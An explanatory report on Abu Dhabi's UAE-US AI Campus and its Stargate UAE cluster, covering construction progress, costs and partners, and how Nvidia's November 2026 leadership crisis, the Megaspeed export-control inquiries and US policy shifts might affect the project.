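# Abu Dhabi's AI campus and the Nvidia crisis of November 2026

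## The campus: its plan, its builders and its progress

The UAE-US AI Campus is a complex of data centers under construction in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its first part needs Nvidia chips and the US government's permission to import them. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a security scandal and returned 11 days later. Did that turmoil put the campus at risk, or do other things limit it more?

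### Measuring a data center in gigawatts

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The older way to measure its size is by floor area. In an explainer on the project, The National (2025) described a small data center as up to about 1,000 square feet (93 square meters) and a large one as more than 50,000.

The industry measures the size of AI sites in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest, gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW), rather than by floor area, because the power a site can draw limits how many graphics processing units (GPUs) it can run. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. This uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025), a post on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering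 society, estimates that one gigawatt of continuous power is enough for roughly a million of Nvidia's top GPUs, allowing for cooling and power conversion. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Some gigawatt figures for data centers cover only the electricity that reaches the computers, known as IT power, while others include the cooling. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, gives IT power. The companies behind the project did not specify which they meant when they announced it, so their figures and Epoch AI's may not match exactly.

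### The plan of May 2025

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, during Trump's state visit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers). Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power, and the site would include a science park. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 would build the campus and run it with several American firms. Nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, close enough for the campus to serve them with little delay.

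The two governments reserved the computing capacity for approved cloud providers and US hyperscalers, the companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that rent out computing on the largest scale. In the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, reported that G42 would keep 20% of the chips in the wider deal and US companies would get the rest.

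Washington had earlier restricted exports of advanced technology to the UAE because of the country's close ties to China, as The Times of Israel noted at the time. In the May announcement, the UAE therefore promised strict measures to prevent diversion, which means passing exported chips to a user or country that the United States has not approved.

A week later, on 22 May, six companies announced the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds AI data centers in the United States. The joint announcement on the UAE president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), describes a 1 GW cluster, a very large number of GPUs wired together to share work. The partners expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the UAE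 would also invest in Stargate's sites in the United States.

The first 200 MW is a fifth of Stargate UAE and only 4% of the campus. Press reports often confuse the three, which matters most for the price. The partners named no cost at the launch, and IEEE ComSoc could say only that similar US projects cost well over $10 billion. In January 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, gave a figure of more than $30 billion. That was 50% more than the spring 2025 forecast, according to Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. The figure makes sense only for the 1 GW Stargate UAE, although Al Olama applied it to a campus "larger than Monaco" and Cabral to a 5 GW project. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for the first gigawatt alone, and Reuters, in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026),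 gave $30 billion as the cost of the 1 GW cluster. Neither Al Olama nor Reuters gave separate costs for buildings and chips, so it is unclear whether their figure covers the same things as Epoch AI's.

Reports also differ on the size of the site. The original announcement gave 26 square kilometers, but Kamel (2025), *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* and Cabral's article give 19.2, about nine times the area of Monaco. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, and neither Kamel nor Cabral explains it. The location became public in 2026, when two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. Reuters also reported in September 2026 that officials would probably spread the later phases over several sites, which would make these area figures obsolete.

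### Who builds, who operates and who supplies

G42 is leading the development of the campus, the UAE's largest AI project. The company is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who is the president's brother, the country's national security adviser, and chair of the government council on AI and advanced technology. These ties make G42 and the state hard to tell apart for a foreign government deciding whether to send the company chips. G42 also has outside backing from the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and from Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion.

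Khazna, G42's data center company, constructs the buildings. It usually works as a colocation landlord, providing space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own computers. It already runs large sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and SemiAnalysis described G42 as by far the dominant player in the UAE's data center market. That experience somewhat reduces the risk of a project this size.

Two American companies are to operate the cluster: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Oracle, a software and cloud company. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to be the cluster's user and thinks G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips.

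Nvidia supplies the campus's computers, Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, which combine GPUs with a central processor. Huang came to Abu Dhabi for the launch and put his name to the announcement. To ship the systems to a customer in the Gulf, Nvidia needs an export license, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, to a named buyer abroad. In November 2025 the department cleared G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips.

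Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, provides networking and security. It joined through a memorandum of understanding as a "preferred technology partner", according to IEEE ComSoc. The joint announcement lists SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, among the partners but does not specify its role. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, praised the UAE as the first country outside America to adopt the Stargate model. Cabral wrote that South Korea has since joined the project, but did not specify in what capacity.

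MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investment company, would be a natural source of money for the campus, but any role for it is unconfirmed. The six companies did not include MGX in their announcement. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* mentions it as a channel for Emirati capital in American technology but does not connect it with the campus.

### What the UAE wants from the project

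The most obvious aim of the campus is to provide income after oil. Reuters called it central to the UAE's ambition to become a global AI power as its economy moves away from oil. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the country, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The UAE would use its land and electricity to run these services and sell them to customers abroad over data cables.

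Al Olama made a different case at a conference in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. The minister predicted that a few AI models would come to dominate the world, and said that the UAE wanted to give other countries "sovereign" alternatives that they could adapt themselves. The UAE's models include Jais, from G42's cloud business Core42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Al Olama described the UAE's offer as an option that "does not look for profit", which is slightly at odds with Xiao's export business. The UAE may be able to gain both influence from the models and revenue from the computing, but reserving the campus for American cloud companies leaves less room for either than the speeches suggest.

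Under its deal with OpenAI, the UAE was also to become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI listed government, energy, health care, education and transport as fields where its tools could be used. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the platform would let every government agency and commercial institution in the country connect its data to the most advanced models.

The UAE also depends on its alliance with the United States. In return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, Reuters reported, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers. Fortune (2025) linked the country's access to chips to a much larger promise to invest $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects. The UAE's economy produces about $540 billion a year. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has presented this dependence as a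 strength. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," he told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in May 2026, as quoted in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that trouble at an American supplier, or a change of policy in Washington, would hurt the UAE more than a country that had diversified.

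### From cleared land to finished buildings

In announcements about the campus, "complete", "delivered" and "online" refer to quite different things. A finished building has walls, power and cooling, but may still be empty. Installed chips are in racks in that building, connected to power, coolant and the network. A cluster in service has passed its tests and does work for users. These stages can be months apart, and nobody can use the computing power until the last one.

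The Commerce Department's May 2025 release mentioned breaking ground on the first gigawatt. Epoch AI, which tracks the site through satellite images and company statements, dates land clearing for the first two buildings to 9 June. A company representative said in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) that work was "well under way" by 16 October. G42 (2025) reported in a press release that day that Khazna had made major progress on the cluster. The company aimed to deliver the first 200 MW in 2026 and expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, although Varghese cautioned in *New update on Stargate UAE* that the full timeline had not yet been confirmed.

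Epoch AI saw two partly built structures in a satellite image from 16 November 2025, and no clear sign that work had begun on any others. That fits the company's account of a 200 MW first phase in two 100 MW buildings.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, gave the most detailed description of the works at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 5 December 2025. He said builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete and the steelwork weighed one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower. More than 5,000 workers were on site. He also narrowed the target, saying the first 200 MW would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026.

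War reached the Gulf in February 2026. *Gulf data center projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, cited people familiar with the matter who said state-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting. By June the official expectation had loosened. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year, and in September Reuters also wrote that the 200 MW was due "this year". G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned. That was true of the original promise, which named only the year, but the third quarter, which Al Mubarak had named, ended without any announcement that the cluster was ready.

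On 8 December 2026, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. Gulf Daily News' *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus* (2026) carried the same news. Both reports appear to rely on G42's statements. A photo caption with Nagraj's article calls the first phase of the campus "now complete", which is easy to misread, since G42 had finished only the two buildings mentioned in the headline.

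The delivery of advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE is well attested, but no public report shows GB300 systems installed in the campus's two new buildings. Al Otaiba announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of chips had reached the country and that more were on the way; Ata reported in *Al Otaiba* that further deliveries would follow in the coming months. The ambassador gave no quantity and did not say the chips were at the campus, whose buildings were seven months from completion. Nvidia chips in the UAE are not necessarily for Stargate, since Fortune reported that Microsoft had gathered more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs there under Biden-era licenses before the campus existed.

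No report shows the cluster in service either. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November 2026, listed 0 MW in operation and projected 200 MW for December. The 0 MW figure is uncertain because the group's latest image of the site was by then a year old. Its analysts based the December date on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, that was running more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings had looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster. The estimate held up well for the construction, as Nagraj's article of 8 December also reports that the developer was about to deliver a 100 MW data center in Ajman. However, Epoch AI's forecast was for working computers, and the evidence available in early December covered only the buildings.

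The embassy's overview of the partnership says the first 500 MW will come online in 2026, but the joint announcement, G42, Mubadala and Reuters all gave 200 MW. Two buildings of 100 MW each cannot supply more than that.

The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE is further off. G42's three-year timeline, counted from October 2025, would end in late 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. It calculates that the builders could finish by the third quarter of 2027 if they had started eight more buildings at once in December 2025, but it thinks a staggered start is more realistic.

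## What happened at Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had run it for 33 years, resigned over his relationship with a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers. The board took him back after President Trump intervened. Several inquiries into Huang and Nvidia were still open in early December.

### From the first report to the resignation

On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was passing information to Beijing. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that US investigators had her under surveillance in a chip-smuggling case when they came across her close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. China's embassy called the allegations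 groundless smears.

Huang admitted the affair to Nvidia. On Sunday 8 November the company's independent directors opened an inquiry and hired outside lawyers to run it, as Dina reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). Nvidia said it had no reason to believe the relationship had compromised national security or its own secrets, and the board still supported Huang.

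Three days later The New York Times reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia vice president who answered directly to him. The next morning, 12 November, the board announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive, president and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one, and Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair (Martin 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*).

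Jones said he expected Nvidia's "customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption". Before the resignation, companies that resell Nvidia's products had already told the trade outlet CRN that a few buyers were uneasy about the security implications and that at least one was holding back a purchase. These reports are weak evidence of any wider loss of demand, since they come second-hand from sellers, one of them anonymous.

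### The board's refusal and its reversal

Huang soon posted online that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked him. The board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him, and Jones told analysts the same on Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November.

Nvidia reported record revenue that day for the quarter that had ended on 25 October, before the first press report about Huang and more than two weeks before the resignation. Any reaction from customers will first appear in the following quarter's results.

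Meanwhile, current and former staff, investors and Silicon Valley figures, including Elon Musk, signed an online petition for Huang's return. On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). The board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer, and Jones stayed on as chair.

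In its announcement, Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candor. It added that, after input from "senior levels of the United States government", the board was confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump, citing Attorney General Todd Blanche, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

This statement was about Huang personally and did not clear Nvidia. Investigations were still going on, and Trump said the company should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with US export controls. Blanche had said earlier in the month that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a spy, as Huamani and Madhani reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

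The administration has been more cautious about Huang's access to secrets. He had a security clearance through the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear programs, so that he could help design computer systems for its laboratories. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 4 December that the department had revoked the clearance when Huang resigned and had "no plans" to restore it, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026).

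Trump took credit for the board's decision. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC, adding that he had been "represented at the board". Huang later gave House investigators a somewhat milder account, saying that Vice President JD Vance had telephoned him and offered to have officials reassure the board, and that he had passed the offer on (NPR, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026). Jones cited the interests of shareholders, employees and customers. The share price had fallen sharply in the week before the vote, and Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said the board "knew it had no choice". The political and financial pressures came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more, but the board did acknowledge that it had relied on the government's assurances.

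Nvidia also announced changes to how it supervises exports. A new committee of independent directors will oversee trade compliance and national security risks, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Both would presumably oversee sales to Abu Dhabi.

### Megaspeed and the chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company that rents out computing power to other businesses. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and renamed Megaspeed in March 2023. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to another Singapore firm, Swiftdata. She remained chief executive, and Megaspeed said she formally left in August 2025.

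US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese customers get around the export controls on advanced Nvidia chips. Someone can buy computers for a data center in, say, Malaysia and then ship them to China, or keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company that uses them over the internet. An inspector who counts the machines can detect the shipment but not the remote use. Washington did not tighten its rules on remote access through Singapore and some neighboring countries until November 2026.

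The best-documented link to China is a rental deal. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Apex took some of those companies' assets as security. The same person said such prepayments are common in the industry, and Alibaba said Apex had never diverted chips covered by US restrictions. The deal shows that a large Chinese customer was paying for computing outside China, but not that anyone smuggled chips.

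The official inquiries began well before the scandal. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department is now conducting a criminal one. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Its authorities looked into Alice Huang's part in that, but not into espionage. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's Singapore site and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

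On 23 November 2026, the day Huang got his job back, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex, and Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The listing bars Megaspeed from buying advanced chips, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and Apex were or would become involved in diversion. That is a lower standard than proof, and Reuters noted that Megaspeed "has not been found to have violated" the rules.

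Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but its response has changed. In December 2025, after a critical Bloomberg report, it said that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and confirmed there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. On 12 November 2026 it said it was examining its own compliance with export controls (AFP, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026), which suggests it does not regard the question as closed. If the lawyers publish their results, the census could show whether the machines are where they should be, though not necessarily who has been using them.

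Nvidia said in November 2026 that claims about Megaspeed diverting chips had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", but it also stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. Huang told the House investigators that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of smuggling. He said he had learned of the "no sell" decision only afterward and did not know why it was made.

### The share price

Nvidia's shares reached a record $239.24 in October. They fell more than 13% in early trading on the day of the resignation, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid alleged affair with suspected spy* (2026), and fell sharply again the following week. On 23 November, moments after Nvidia announced Huang's return, they opened 33% higher at $165.57, which implies a price of about $124 the previous Friday, a little over half the October record. The jump recovered just over a third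 of the loss since that record.

Technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November, before the board opened its inquiry, so the crisis did not cause the whole fall. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed that day's losses to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The effects of the crisis and of these worries are hard to separate, because the later drop in Nvidia's shares pulled other AI companies down with it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

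The rise on 23 November is a cleaner measure of what investors thought Huang was worth, because it followed a single piece of news, though it probably also reflected some relief that the government was on Nvidia's side. The rally spread well beyond Nvidia, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 5% that day.

Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% on 4 December, the day the company disclosed problems with its internal controls. Most of the fall came before the disclosure, which was published late in the day. The shares lost only a little over 1% in after-hours trading.

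### The inquiries still under way

Nvidia made that disclosure in a notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explaining why its full quarterly report would be late. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, quoted the main admissions: senior managers had "failed to report their relationships" as company policy required, and staff had not passed earlier reports about one former executive to the right people. Nvidia said such failures could allow a material error in its accounts to go unnoticed, but did not say it had found one. It planned to file the report within the five extra days the rules allow.

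The board's inquiry has grown since 8 November. It first covered whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang broke US law or company policy. It now also covers Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees. Ajay Puri, the former head of sales, is under review too, as is his relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. More important for Nvidia's foreign customers, the lawyers are looking for breaches of export control rules. Nvidia is reevaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules. The Wall Street Journal reports that the SEC has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

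Huang's House interview took place on 1 December. The Associated Press had expected three committees to take part, but the official accounts mention two, the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They questioned him under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, and he answered "I do not recall" 138 times. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said export compliance was the job of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whom the lawmakers interviewed the next day.

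The committee's summary, published by its Republican majority, is harsher in places than the testimony. It states as fact that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Huang's phone and computer at least once. According to NPR's report on the transcript, Huang first said he did not believe she had. When pressed, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024. That would have given her an opportunity, but it is not evidence that she used it.

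The interview produced no finding of wrongdoing. When the two Republican chairmen released the transcript on 4 December, they accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security and called for export control legislation before the end of the year (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

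Huang made his most important concession at a three-hour public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers, which then pass to data centers and cloud companies, so the computers can be diverted at many points.

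During the hearing, Trump posted that the government's investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be left to get on with his work if it found nothing important. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve its records, and other members wanted to subpoena its directors, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department decides which chips Nvidia may send to Abu Dhabi, is due to appear on 17 December. The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not.

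## Four views of what the crisis means for the campus

As far as is publicly known, none of the inquiries into Nvidia centers on Abu Dhabi. But on the day Huang resigned, Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) pointed out that the fallout for the region could be significant, because access to Nvidia's chips had become central to Gulf governments' technology plans. Six days later, on 18 November, Hancock (2026) asked two think-tank analysts what the scandal meant for the region in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, written for Fortune. Nvidia's chair had said the day before that the board would not take Huang back, and the analysts' forecasts assume he would not return.

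In November 2026, some commentators thought agreements between governments would protect the deals, while others thought losing Huang would slow them down. Gulf governments reportedly worried more about Washington than about Nvidia. After Huang's return, one article argued that Gulf companies might even gain.

### Agreements between governments protect the deals

Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington who studies technology and geopolitics, expected the existing partnerships to survive. He told Hancock that the Gulf's relationship with Nvidia was "pretty solid and institutional at this point". Nvidia's deals with G42 and with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, rest on agreements that the governments had already made. On this account, Huang had promoted the arrangement, but it did not depend on him and would continue under his successor.

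The history of the campus supports Soliman. Two presidents unveiled it, and the promises the UAE made to Washington in return for chips do not depend on who runs Nvidia. The United States also has its own reasons to want the Gulf's help. In July, Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) described the Gulf states as emerging partners in building the physical infrastructure of AI, and cited a recent tour of the region by Secretary of State Marco Rubio as evidence of the change.

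The plans had also survived a war. In mid-October, two weeks before the first press report about Huang, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said that the conflict with Iran had not changed AI plans in the Middle East (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). As a supplier, Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but builders did keep working on the campus.

The weakness in Soliman's argument is that an agreement between governments offers no protection if one of them changes its mind. Relying on Washington's word makes the deals less vulnerable to a scandal at Nvidia but more vulnerable to a change in US policy. G42 plans to complete the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE by late 2028, shortly before Trump's term ends. The campus's other four gigawatts will probably need the consent of a later administration, which may feel less bound by what Trump agreed in Abu Dhabi.

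### Huang's own ties were worth something

Sam Winter-Levy, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who works on the geopolitics of AI, gave more weight to Huang himself. He called Huang "the public face of Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch", the argument that countries should have AI computing and models of their own. He also thought Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders would be "hard to replace quickly".

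Huang's travels support this. He came to Abu Dhabi for the launch of Stargate UAE. In November 2025 he was one of a few American technology leaders invited to meet the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, during the prince's visit to the White House. Trump hosted the prince, Huang and Elon Musk at an investment forum on 19 November, and hours later the Commerce Department authorized the chip exports to G42 and Humain. Soliman and Winter-Levy could both cite that sequence as evidence, because the government made the decision but Nvidia's chief executive was present when the leaders met. It is impossible to tell from the timing alone whether his presence changed anything.

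Other analysts also saw Huang's exit as a turning point. *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game*, published in The National on 19 November 2026, considered the effects from the Gulf to China. Analysts at the time thought he was unlikely to return.

Neither Soliman nor Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to abandon a contract, and both expected new business to slow. Winter-Levy assumed that Nvidia would honor its existing contracts in the Gulf. He expected "fewer splashy announcements of new deals" and more attention to compliance, including end-use checks, which are inspections of whether exported chips are where they should be and are used as approved. Soliman said that Huang mattered a lot and that "losing him as the main driver takes something off the table". The main difference is that Winter-Levy foresaw a more cautious company, while Soliman spoke only of lost momentum.

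Both forecasts imply little danger to the first 200 MW and probably not much to the rest of Stargate UAE, which Nvidia has publicly committed to supply. The later phases of the campus would be more exposed to a slowdown in new deals. More end-use checks might delay some deliveries but could also make it easier for US officials to approve later ones.

### The danger lies in Washington

According to Hancock, Gulf governments were more immediately concerned that the upheaval might make Washington more reluctant to approve further exports of advanced chips, which would slow construction across the region. This could happen even if Nvidia remained as eager to sell and G42 as eager to buy, because the chips could not be exported without US permission.

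Hancock set out the reasoning in a Fortune newsletter on the same day, *U.S. export controls and Nvidia’s leadership transition remain key watchpoints* (2026). US politicians fear that China gets American chips through intermediaries, and the scandal has heightened that fear. The Gulf states are plausible intermediaries because they do a lot of business with Chinese technology companies. Alibaba's cloud division announced in September that it would expand its data centers and AI services in the UAE, and two months later the Commerce Department blacklisted Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. A skeptical senator might raise this kind of association, although it does not connect Alibaba with the campus. Democratic senators had already demanded safeguards on the Gulf chip deals in May 2025. Their party will control both chambers of Congress from January, so Hancock expects closer scrutiny of Gulf deals.

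On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that requires data centers abroad to get a license before they supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies based in China or 21 other embargoed countries. PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that questions were mounting about how the department had allowed such loopholes.

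The rule restricts who may use the computers but does not limit how many chips the UAE can buy. Its direct effect on the campus may be small, since the two governments reserved the computing there for American companies and other approved providers. It could still cause trouble indirectly. The Financial Times reported that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response, as cited by Deutscher (2026) in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*. This shows that a rule about customers can delay hardware, though it is not evidence that anyone held back chips for Abu Dhabi.

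However, the department had relaxed its rules for the UAE in July. It allowed approved Emirati bodies, including G42, to receive advanced chips under broader exceptions, with no cap on the number. By 18 November, the department had not reversed that decision in response to the scandal.

### The Gulf could gain

The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) took a more hopeful view on 26 November, three days after Huang's return. It suggested that trouble at Nvidia and uncertainty about US policy could help Gulf technology companies. The argument depends largely on what Trump had threatened to do.

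At a White House news conference on 20 November, Trump said that American companies could build data centers in other countries but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them if they did. He admitted he had not yet told his officials. Mollman (2026) noted in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump did not say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start. His only example was a project in Finland. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing but published no policy that day, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026).

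Trump's proposed tax also faces a legal obstacle, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval or try to penalize companies with powers he already has (Bragg 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Deutscher pointed out that many cloud data centers abroad hold AI chips but also do ordinary computing, so it is unclear which of them the tax would cover.

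Trump justified the tax by saying that data centers should stay in America "because China will take all of them". Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that he also said at the news conference he would love to see Huang get a second chance. So at one event he backed the former head of the company that supplies the campus's chips and threatened the kind of American companies that are supposed to fill it.

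The best argument that the Gulf could gain starts with the difficulty of building data centers in the United States. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, which Jesse Marks wrote in September for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that about a fifth of planned data centers could face delays if electricity grids do not improve. These pressures were leading American companies to look abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE hoped to attract some of them. The midterm elections then made the problem worse. By November, voters had favored limits on development in 52 of the 53 data center measures on state and local ballots, according to figures that Bragg took from the election site Ballotpedia.

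A tax on American companies that build abroad could change who profits from this opportunity rather than end it. Companies could avoid the tax by renting space from a Gulf company instead of building their own. Khazna already rents out space this way. Some demand would also remain because companies often need data centers in other regions to respond quickly to users there or to comply with local laws on where data is processed.

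This works only if the tax exempts companies that rent data centers rather than build them. Trump wants the data centers themselves to be in the United States, so officials drafting the tax would have good reason to cover rented ones too. That would badly hurt the campus, which is meant mainly for American companies. Khazna would have to find other tenants that Washington would accept.

A Gulf company that built for its own use would still need American chips and permission to import them. An administration that had turned against data centers abroad could refuse that permission without going to Congress. The part of the argument about Nvidia is weaker still, because Gulf technology companies are mostly Nvidia's customers, not its competitors, and it is hard to see what they would gain from its difficulties.

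*Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), from the Middle East business publication MEED, drew the opposite conclusion on 23 November, that the threat added policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. This reading is more convincing for a campus designed around American tenants. Trump could exempt a project that he unveiled himself, but he did not say what would happen to it.

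### What Huang's return changed

The argument about Huang's personal ties became much weaker on 23 November, when he got his job back and Nvidia regained his contacts in the Gulf. The analysts who had thought a comeback unlikely were proved wrong within four days. Winter-Levy had expected a change of leadership to make Nvidia more careful. His prediction of greater care still looks sound despite Huang's return, because the company's new compliance measures and the open investigations will very likely affect how it handles large orders from abroad.

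Soliman's forecast is harder to judge because Huang's eleven-day absence was too short to show whether the deals would have held without him. The way Huang returned gives Soliman some indirect support, since the Trump administration evidently cared enough about Nvidia's leadership to reassure the board, but it also shows how much can depend on what one president wants.

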